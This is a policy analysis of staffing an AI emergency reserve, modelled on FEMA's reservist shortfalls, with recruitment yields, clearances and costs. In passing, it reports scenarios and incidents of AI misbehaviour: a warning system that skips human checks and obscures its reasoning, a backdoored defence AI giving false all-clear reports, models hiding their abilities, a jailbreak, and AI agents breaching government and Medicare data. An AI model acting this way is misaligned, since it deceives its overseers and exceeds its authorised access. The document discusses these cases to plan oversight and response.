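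Bad incentives seem to be part of the problem. Reservists get a pay rise when they qualify, and cadre managers have targets for how many people should be qualified, so both put pressure on coaches to sign people off. One coach admitted signing off tasks for a woman who wasn't ready. FEMA later sent her to a small disaster, where she was the only person responsible for her area and couldn't do the work.

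Sending unprepared staff also takes up the time of their more experienced colleagues. After Hurricane Helene, FEMA deployed staff who normally manage grants and had little experience of disaster response. Less experienced staff at its aid centres often had to pass survivors' applications to colleagues who knew the rules, which slowed everyone down. By December 2024, FEMA had a backlog of about 500,000 of these applications.

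### From 100 names to 18, or to six

These figures give a rough estimate of how many qualified people FEMA could send to a new disaster for every 100 on its roster. In June 2017, two months before Harvey, 56% of the disaster workforce was available, according to a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News. By the time Maria struck, 18 of the 23 cadres had 25% or less of their workforce available. The table uses 25% for Maria, which equals or exceeds the actual share in those 18 cadres.

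| For every 100 people on the roster | Harvey | Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 56 | 25 |
| Agree to go | 39 | 13 |
| Hold the "qualified" label for the job | 18 | 6 |

This estimate is rough because it combines figures for different groups and dates. The last row uses the October 2017 figure for both storms, which probably makes the Harvey response look worse than it was, since FEMA still had some of its best people available then. The Maria column leaves out everyone already working on Harvey or Irma, so it shows only how many more people FEMA could find for a third disaster.

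The gap is large even for Harvey. Much of it comes from the last step, so a planner who counted only the people who turned up would still overestimate the reserve's capacity by a factor of two.

### The 2022 job-protection law

FEMA struggled to recruit people with regular jobs because reservists had no right to return to those jobs after deployment. The Lincoln Daily News reported in 2018 that most reservists were recent graduates or retirees who didn't need steady work. FEMA had long asked Congress to protect reservists' jobs, according to Government Executive's *Deployed FEMA Responders Will Receive New Job Protections* (2022). A U.S. Senate committee report cites a 2018 RAND study that described job protection as critical to recruiting and keeping reservists.

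The Congressional Budget Office expected the resulting law to lead to about five more complaints against employers each year and to cost the government a total of less than $500,000 over five years. The FORCE Act would copy this law for the executive reserve.

The U.S. Congress protected reservists both while they train and while they respond to disasters. It also let FEMA's administrator excuse them from notifying their employer when the emergency makes this impossible, and no court can review that decision. But reservists doing disaster work are protected only if the President has declared a disaster or emergency. An AI reserve that copied this rule might leave its members unprotected in the first days of an incident.

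It isn't clear whether the law has helped with recruitment. The number of reservists fell by 15%, from 7,869 in October 2021 to 6,674 in April 2026, but a hiring freeze covered the last 15 months of that period. FEMA hired more people in fiscal year 2024 (4,275) than in 2023 (3,952), although these figures cover all its staff. The best test would be whether reservists now decline fewer deployments. FEMA tracks how many requests its staff accept, but it doesn't seem to have published a comparison from before and after the law.

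### Burnout and the cuts of 2025 and 2026

FEMA was losing people well before the freeze. Some experienced reservists left after 2012, when FEMA required them to deploy for more days and moved many into more junior roles. The pandemic then turned a seasonal job into a year-round one. Chris Currie, who leads GAO's work on FEMA, told a House hearing in January 2022 that the staff were tired and under more pressure than ever, according to Defense One (2022). FEMA blamed burnout and departures for the shortfall that GAO reported in 2023, according to Government Executive's *FEMA Is Losing Employees at an Alarming Rate* (2023).

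Staffing in FEMA's cadres had begun to recover by 2024. In October 2023, 13 of the 23 cadres were less than 70% full, but by November 2024 only nine were.

The administration's cuts then reversed much of this progress. In fiscal year 2025, 4,321 people left FEMA, 55% more than the year before. Between October 2025 and mid-May 2026, the agency hired 134 people and lost 2,545. The hiring freeze ended in May 2026, but only for certain priority jobs.

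FEMA's offices had recommended keeping about 23,000 staff, but the plan FEMA submitted in December 2025 would have cut the total to 11,383. GAO found no sign that anyone had based the lower number on an analysis of what FEMA needs. FEMA also suspended its staffing targets in 2025, so it's no longer possible to say how short of staff it is.

### How much of this applies to AI

An AI reserve would probably have far more of its members available. If the government called on it only once every few years, nobody would still be working on the last emergency or tired from it, so the 30% who declined for Harvey seem a better guide than the 48% who declined for Maria. But more than 30% might decline, because most AI specialists would have a demanding job to leave, while many of FEMA's reservists had no other job.

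Long gaps between emergencies would make it much harder to train an AI reserve. From January 2024 to August 2025, FEMA never had fewer than 71 disasters and emergencies with staff in the field, so a trainee could usually find somewhere to practise. Even so, people in all 14 focus groups described obstacles to completing their task books, such as too few coaches, courses or deployments. Members of an AI reserve might never handle a real incident. They would have to learn from exercises, and the people who judged their performance should have no stake in how many passed.

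FEMA can also replace people more easily than a reserve of AI experts could. It hired 4,095 local residents between August and November 2017, and a sensible person can learn many disaster jobs fairly quickly. Nobody could train 4,000 people in four months to work out whether an AI model was hiding its abilities. If only three reservists knew how to do this and one declined, the software would have just two others to contact.

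Employers would also find AI specialists harder to spare, especially if the same emergency affected the company. Retirees would help less than they do at FEMA, because knowledge of AI models goes out of date quickly.

Mistakes about who is qualified would also matter more in a small reserve, since an AI response team might have only a few people. In one minor disaster, FEMA had to send home several "qualified" people who couldn't do their jobs, which left a single supervisor to do all the work.

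## How much expertise reserves could supply in an AI emergency

FEMA knows in advance most of the jobs a hurricane will create. Governments have much less experience of AI emergencies, but the technical work would probably fall into five groups. Some of it would need people who are used to working with frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. Good cybersecurity or software reservists could do much of the rest.

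### The technical work

| Job | What it involves | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Finding out what it can do and whether its safeguards hold | People who evaluate frontier models |
| Reading logs | Working out what a model or an attacker did, and when | Mostly cyber and software reservists |
| Judging the company's account | Checking whether the developer's explanation fits the evidence | People who have built or tested frontier models and have no stake in the company |
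| Containing a compromised system | Cutting off access, finding copies, keeping essential services going | Mostly cyber reservists, with the system's operators |
| Advising on a shutdown | Predicting the effects of turning a model off, or leaving it on | Both kinds, plus people who know the affected industry |

Testing AI models needs the most specialised people. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK's AI Security Institute trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm. A security engineer from a bank could learn to do this, but probably not in the first week of an emergency.

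A volunteer from Ohio's cyber reserve could follow the logs of an AI agent that breaks into a network, because the agent leaves many of the same traces as a human hacker, such as logins and file transfers. The model's written reasoning is harder to interpret because it may not show why the model acted as it did. One scenario in the Institute for Law & AI report by O'Brien and colleagues involves a military warning system that skips required human checks and then obscures its reasoning when investigators question it.

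Containment can require both kinds of expert. In another of the report's scenarios, power grid operators suspect that a hostile state has hidden a backdoor in the AI system that defends their networks. The system keeps reporting no problems while unexplained power fluctuations become more frequent. The operators can't turn it off without disrupting the grid. Cyber reservists could monitor the network by other means and help prepare manual controls, but finding the backdoor would take people who study how models work internally.

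The report sorts AI security experts into eight categories and lists the ones that each of its seven scenarios would need. Counting them gives a rough idea of whom to recruit:

| Skill | Scenarios that need it, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 7 |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | 6 |
| Interactions between several AI agents | 4 |
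| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | 4 |
| Defence against attacks on models | 4 |
| Data integrity and forensics | 4 |
| Systems safety and governance | 1 |
| Security of AI applications | 0 |

The zero for application security looks like a mistake, because that field includes defending against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and one of the scenarios begins with one. The top two rows seem more reliable, but they cover the skills that cyber reservists are least likely to have.

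### The permanent teams to be reinforced

The most obvious team for reservists to join is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests new models for the Commerce Department. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CAISSI doesn't seem to publish a headcount, but if each employee cost $300,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, its budget would pay for about 33 people.

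The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. The United States probably has a much smaller government testing team, even though most of the leading AI companies are based there.

CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a leader. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, and its officials were informally reporting to a White House office. Some hope this will bring it more money and influence, while critics worry about political interference.

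Reservists need a stable team to join, so these problems matter as much as the budget. Fifty reservists arriving at a centre with an acting director might spend their first days finding out who was in charge.

Besides CAISSI, reservists could be based at the National Security Agency, which has a key role in the government's voluntary model-testing programme, as DiMolfetta reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency has far more experience than CAISSI of handling secrets, but reservists would probably need a high-level clearance to do much there. The Institute for Law & AI also mentions the National Laboratories and the military's research agency, DARPA, but finds that the government's AI teams are typically small and overextended.

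### AI reserves proposed in 2025 and 2026

Four recent proposals would create a reserve specifically for AI.

| Reserve | Proposed by | Date |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Reserve Corps | Institute for Law & AI | November 2025 |
| Tech Force Reserve | America First Policy Institute | March 2026 |
| AI National Security Strategic Reserve | President Trump | June 2026 |
| Cleared AI Talent Reserve | Americans for Responsible Innovation | After the June 2026 order |

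O'Brien and colleagues designed the National AI Reserve Corps for crises like those above. Its members would be special government employees who train together regularly and have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the corps could be housed in the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or CAISI's parent agency. The institute considers the corps the only one of its six recommendations that might be enough by itself.

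*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, proposes the Tech Force Reserve as a part-time companion to the US Tech Force. The brief is mostly about helping the government adopt AI, so the reservists might spend more time building software than preparing for emergencies. Mahmood also proposes giving agencies a new power to hire "Highly Qualified AI Experts", because pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make people sell their shares put off many candidates.

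The government is already working on President Trump's version of a reserve. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, he ordered the Office of Personnel Management to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government within 120 days, by 3 October. The order set no completion date. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises "top non-governmental experts" but gives no target number.

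*Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* reports that, according to the draft recruitment site the agency published by mistake on 1 December, members would probably be special government employees and would never advise on matters connected to their own employers. Officials were still working on the conflict-of-interest rules, which suggests that the reserve wasn't ready to activate anyone. Dan Meyer, a lawyer, warned that strict ethics rules apply even to unpaid roles and that earlier attempts had been difficult.

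The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", but the public text never uses the phrase again. A classified annex may cover it. The definition focuses on AI systems that lose data or stop performing properly. It clearly covers a faulty military system, but it's less clear whether it covers an agent that breaks into power companies without malfunctioning.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to use the annual defense act to create a similar reserve that the government could activate at short notice in a crisis. It argues in *America's military is racing to integrate AI* that a law would give the reserve its own funding and make it harder for a later administration to drop. The reserve would also process members' clearances in advance. A law would help, but the National Defense Executive Reserve has had a legal basis for decades, yet was in poor shape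 by 1983. An AI reserve would also need a manager with a budget and a reason to keep the membership list up to date.

NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* already gives the government one simple way to find experts, by inviting people to register interest in federal jobs, guest research posts and other arrangements. It could give recruiters a useful list of names, but filling in the form doesn't give people a clearance or oblige them to serve when called.

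### How long the 2026 episodes lasted

Three events in 2026 give some idea of how quickly reservists would have to start work.

On 12 June, a week after the President ordered the new reserve, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned 19 days later, on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In a case like this, the government needs people who can test the models and judge whether they are safe to restore. If someone had begun Top Secret vetting on 12 June and it had taken the average time, they would have finished on 7 November, more than four months after the models returned.

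The second event was even shorter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company itself decided to pause. If the government had wanted independent advice on whether to let training resume, reservists would have had 11 days to provide it.

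No reserve could have shortened the delay in the third event. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), so it couldn't have called up reservists to respond any earlier.

The United States had a similar surprise in late September, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website (DiMolfetta, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, 2026). Former officials had warned about such intrusions only a month earlier. For incidents like these, a legal duty to report quickly would probably help more than several hundred extra experts.

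### From 1,000 members to 50, or 360

The number of reservists who could actually help is:

**ready capacity = members × share who come × share cleared × share with the needed skill**

The table applies this to a reserve of 1,000 people. The shares are assumptions, chosen to show how much they matter.

| | Cautious | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Share who come | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Share cleared | 0.5 | 0.9 |
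| Share with the needed skill | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **People at work** | **50** | **360** |
| Person-days in a 19-day episode | 500 | 3,600 |
| Person-days in an 11-day episode | 200 | 1,440 |

The person-day totals are based on an activation time of five days. That leaves 14 days of the longer episode, or about ten working days, and six days of the shorter one, or about four working days. Reservists would probably work some weekends in a real emergency, which would increase the totals for the longer episode by up to 40%.

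Because the formula multiplies the shares, improving any of them by a tenth has the same effect, but some have more room to improve than others. Starting from the cautious case, the reserve would supply 80 people if only the share who come rose to 0.8, 90 if only the share cleared rose to 0.9, and 125 if only the share with the needed skill rose to 0.5. Skill therefore matters most on these assumptions. It is also the hardest to fix, because paperwork cannot give a web developer the skills to test a frontier model.

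### What the evidence suggests

For turnout, the best guide is FEMA's estimated 39 out of every 100 people on the roster for Hurricane Harvey.

Two figures give a rough idea of how many people in a reserve might have the skills they need. In Wisconsin's cyber corps, 62 of 216 members (29%) were qualified to respond to incidents. At FEMA, 46% of staff in the field in October 2017 were labeled "qualified" for the job they were doing. AI expertise, which neither figure measures, is rarer than either kind of skill.

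No reserve seems to publish the share of its members with a current clearance, and in a new reserve that share could be close to zero. In September 2026, about 250 people whom CISA had already chosen to hire were still waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

If 39% of members turned out, a reserve of 1,000 would yield between 57 people (if 29% were skilled, still assuming 50% could be cleared) and 161 (if 46% were skilled, still assuming 90% could be cleared). Over ten working days, they would supply 570 to 1,610 person-days. The optimistic case of 360 people therefore looks out of reach for a reserve recruited in the usual way.

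Even 57 could be too high, because the formula works only if the shares are independent, and they probably aren't. The people who know most about frontier models tend to work at AI companies, which makes them less likely to hold a clearance and harder to spare in an AI emergency.

For example, in the cautious case 200 of the 1,000 members have the needed skill. If only a quarter of those 200 came, and only a quarter of those who came had a clearance, the reserve would field about 12 of them instead of 50. It could still truthfully report that half of its members had come and that half were cleared. To know the reserve's real capacity, a manager would have to count the people who had the skill, came and were cleared.

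Recusal would reduce the number again, because some of those 12 would work for the company under investigation or own its shares.

### Raising the yield

Giving members security clearances in advance is probably the easiest improvement. Even a preliminary approval takes about 11 days at the Secret level and 24 at Top Secret, so an uncleared reservist could miss most or all of a 19-day episode. The government could also let more people qualify. The Institute for Law & AI notes that rules on past drug use may exclude or discourage experts, especially from places like Silicon Valley, and suggests considering a shorter period of past use or granting more waivers. Neither change would help the many AI experts in America who aren't citizens, so a reserve should have some unclassified work for them.

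Access to the model matters just as much, although it isn't in the formula. If a company's lawyers took a week to agree to let reservists in, the ten working days in a 19-day episode would fall to about five, halving the reserve's output. Agencies could settle most of the terms of access beforehand, including which computers reservists would use, what they could copy and who would own their findings.

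The White House memorandum directed defense and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include joint red-team exercises and help with vetting staff. Reservists could join the exercises and get to know the companies' systems and the officials they would advise. But the partnerships are voluntary, and a company that expected an investigation might become less willing to participate.

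Exercises would also replace some of the guesses with measurements. A manager could call all 1,000 members on an ordinary Tuesday, ask them to report by Thursday, and count how many had come, logged in and opened a test file. This would take two days of everyone's time, and the first results would probably be poor. People might respond better in a real emergency, but the test would at least reveal wrong phone numbers and expired clearances.

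The best recruits may be former evaluators who tested frontier models for a government or an independent organisation. They have the scarcest skill, and those who worked for the US government may already have been vetted. They are also less likely than AI company staff to own shares in a developer. A centre with a few dozen employees doesn't produce many former evaluators, but a reserve doesn't need many.

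A carefully chosen reserve could be much smaller. If 80% of its members came, 90% had a clearance and 80% had the needed skill, 100 members would yield about 58 people, more than the 1,000-member reserve would yield in the cautious case. Keeping in touch with 100 people would also be far easier.

### Evaluators already inside a company

Anthropic has tried an arrangement that removes most of the delays. In October 2026 it gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

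Six people would supply only about 80 person-days in a 19-day episode, while the 50 reservists in the cautious case would supply 500. But the six could start on the first morning and would already know the company's systems and staff. For an urgent question, such as whether a model can copy itself to other computers, one well-informed evaluator on day one may be more useful than ten reservists on day six.

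The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look slightly stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, while METR's staff don't work for any agency and are at Anthropic because the company agreed to have them. They might not be able to read classified evidence, and they can help with only the companies that let them in.

A government could avoid some of these problems by agreeing in advance with METR and the company that the evaluators would brief officials in an emergency. It could also appoint a few of them as special government employees and give them security clearances beforehand. If five leading companies each had six such evaluators, 30 people would have the right skill and access from the start. However, an evaluator who had worked closely with a company's staff for a year might find it harder to criticise them, so it would still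 make sense to have some reservists from elsewhere.

### Can AI agents do some of the work?

AI agents can already do software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, so they could replace some of the labour in a reserve. They seem best suited to reading logs, writing test programs and trying thousands of prompts on a model overnight. If half of the 500 person-days in the cautious case went on tasks like these, and agents could do 80% of them, they would save 200 person-days. Agents would also be available immediately, and the government wouldn't have to return them to an employer.

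Using AI agents would mostly reduce the need for general software reservists. People with experience of frontier models would still have to choose the tests, notice when a result made no sense and explain the findings to officials. Agents might increase demand for these people by producing more results for them to check.

The bigger difficulty is trusting the agents, because one from the company under investigation might share the fault that investigators are looking for. In the power grid scenario, part of the problem was reassuring reports from an AI system that was supposed to detect attacks. A different company's model would reduce this risk, although both models might miss the same things. A person should probably check a random sample of the agents' work by hand, including logs the agents marked as harmless.

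Agencies would also need to prepare to use AI agents. An agency can't put classified logs into an ordinary chatbot, so it would need approved models on secure computers, and enough computing power to run many copies at once. The White House memorandum orders defense and intelligence agencies to make it easier to bring in advanced models from several suppliers. That would help if an emergency made one model unavailable, because an agency whose agents all ran on that model could lose much of its extra labour when it needed it.

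On balance, AI agents are a good reason to build a smaller reserve with more specialised members, but a weak reason to have none, because the officials who order a shutdown will want advice from people who can be held accountable for it.

### The same money spent on permanent staff

The labour a reserve provides also has to be weighed against what permanent employees could do for the same money. Michigan's plan for a larger cyber corps would have cost $15,000 per member each year. At that rate, a 1,000-person AI reserve would cost $15 million a year. CISA's cyber specialists cost about $440,000 each with their equipment, so the same $15 million would pay for about 34 permanent experts.

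| | Reserve, cautious | Reserve, optimistic | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| At work on the first day | Few or none | Few or none | 34 |
| Person-days in a 19-day episode | 500 | 3,600 | About 440 |
| Person-days in the rest of the year | Exercises | Exercises | About 8,400 |

The permanent staff would provide nearly as much labour during the emergency as the cautious reserve, and would spend the rest of the year testing models, some of which might prevent an emergency. They would also have fewer conflicts of interest, and no outside employer would have to be persuaded to release them.

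Both costs are uncertain. An AI reserve would probably cost more per member than Michigan's corps because its members would need clearances and federal ethics reviews. That would strengthen the case for permanent staff. But leading AI researchers earn much more than CISA's specialists. If each cost $1 million a year, $15 million would pay for only 15, and federal pay limits might prevent the government from hiring any.

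The strongest argument for a reserve is that its members keep working at the frontier, whereas a permanent evaluator who left an AI company three years ago may know little about how it now trains its models. Cost is a good reason not to keep hundreds of AI specialists on staff, but a weaker reason not to hire 34, which would roughly double CAISSI's size if the estimate of its current size is correct.

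The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger expansion that would give the centre its own emergency response directorate, special hiring powers and competitive pay. Representative Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of a bill to put the centre into law, has said it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. At $440,000 per person, the extra $90 million would pay for about 200 experts, though much of it might have to go on computing.

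Hiring people who can evaluate a frontier model would take time. The US Tech Force needed most of a year to hire its first 500 engineers, and it had a much larger pool of candidates.

The number of permanent staff also limits how many reservists the government can use. If one employee can direct five newcomers, a centre with 33 employees could absorb about 165 reservists, but only if it stopped all its other work. Most of the 360 people in the optimistic case would have nobody to direct them. Until CAISSI is larger, an extra million dollars would probably do more good spent on CAISSI than on more reservists. A reserve of about 100 well-chosen people would still be worth starting at the same time, since at $15,000 each it would cost $1.5 million a year, about as much as three or four permanent experts.
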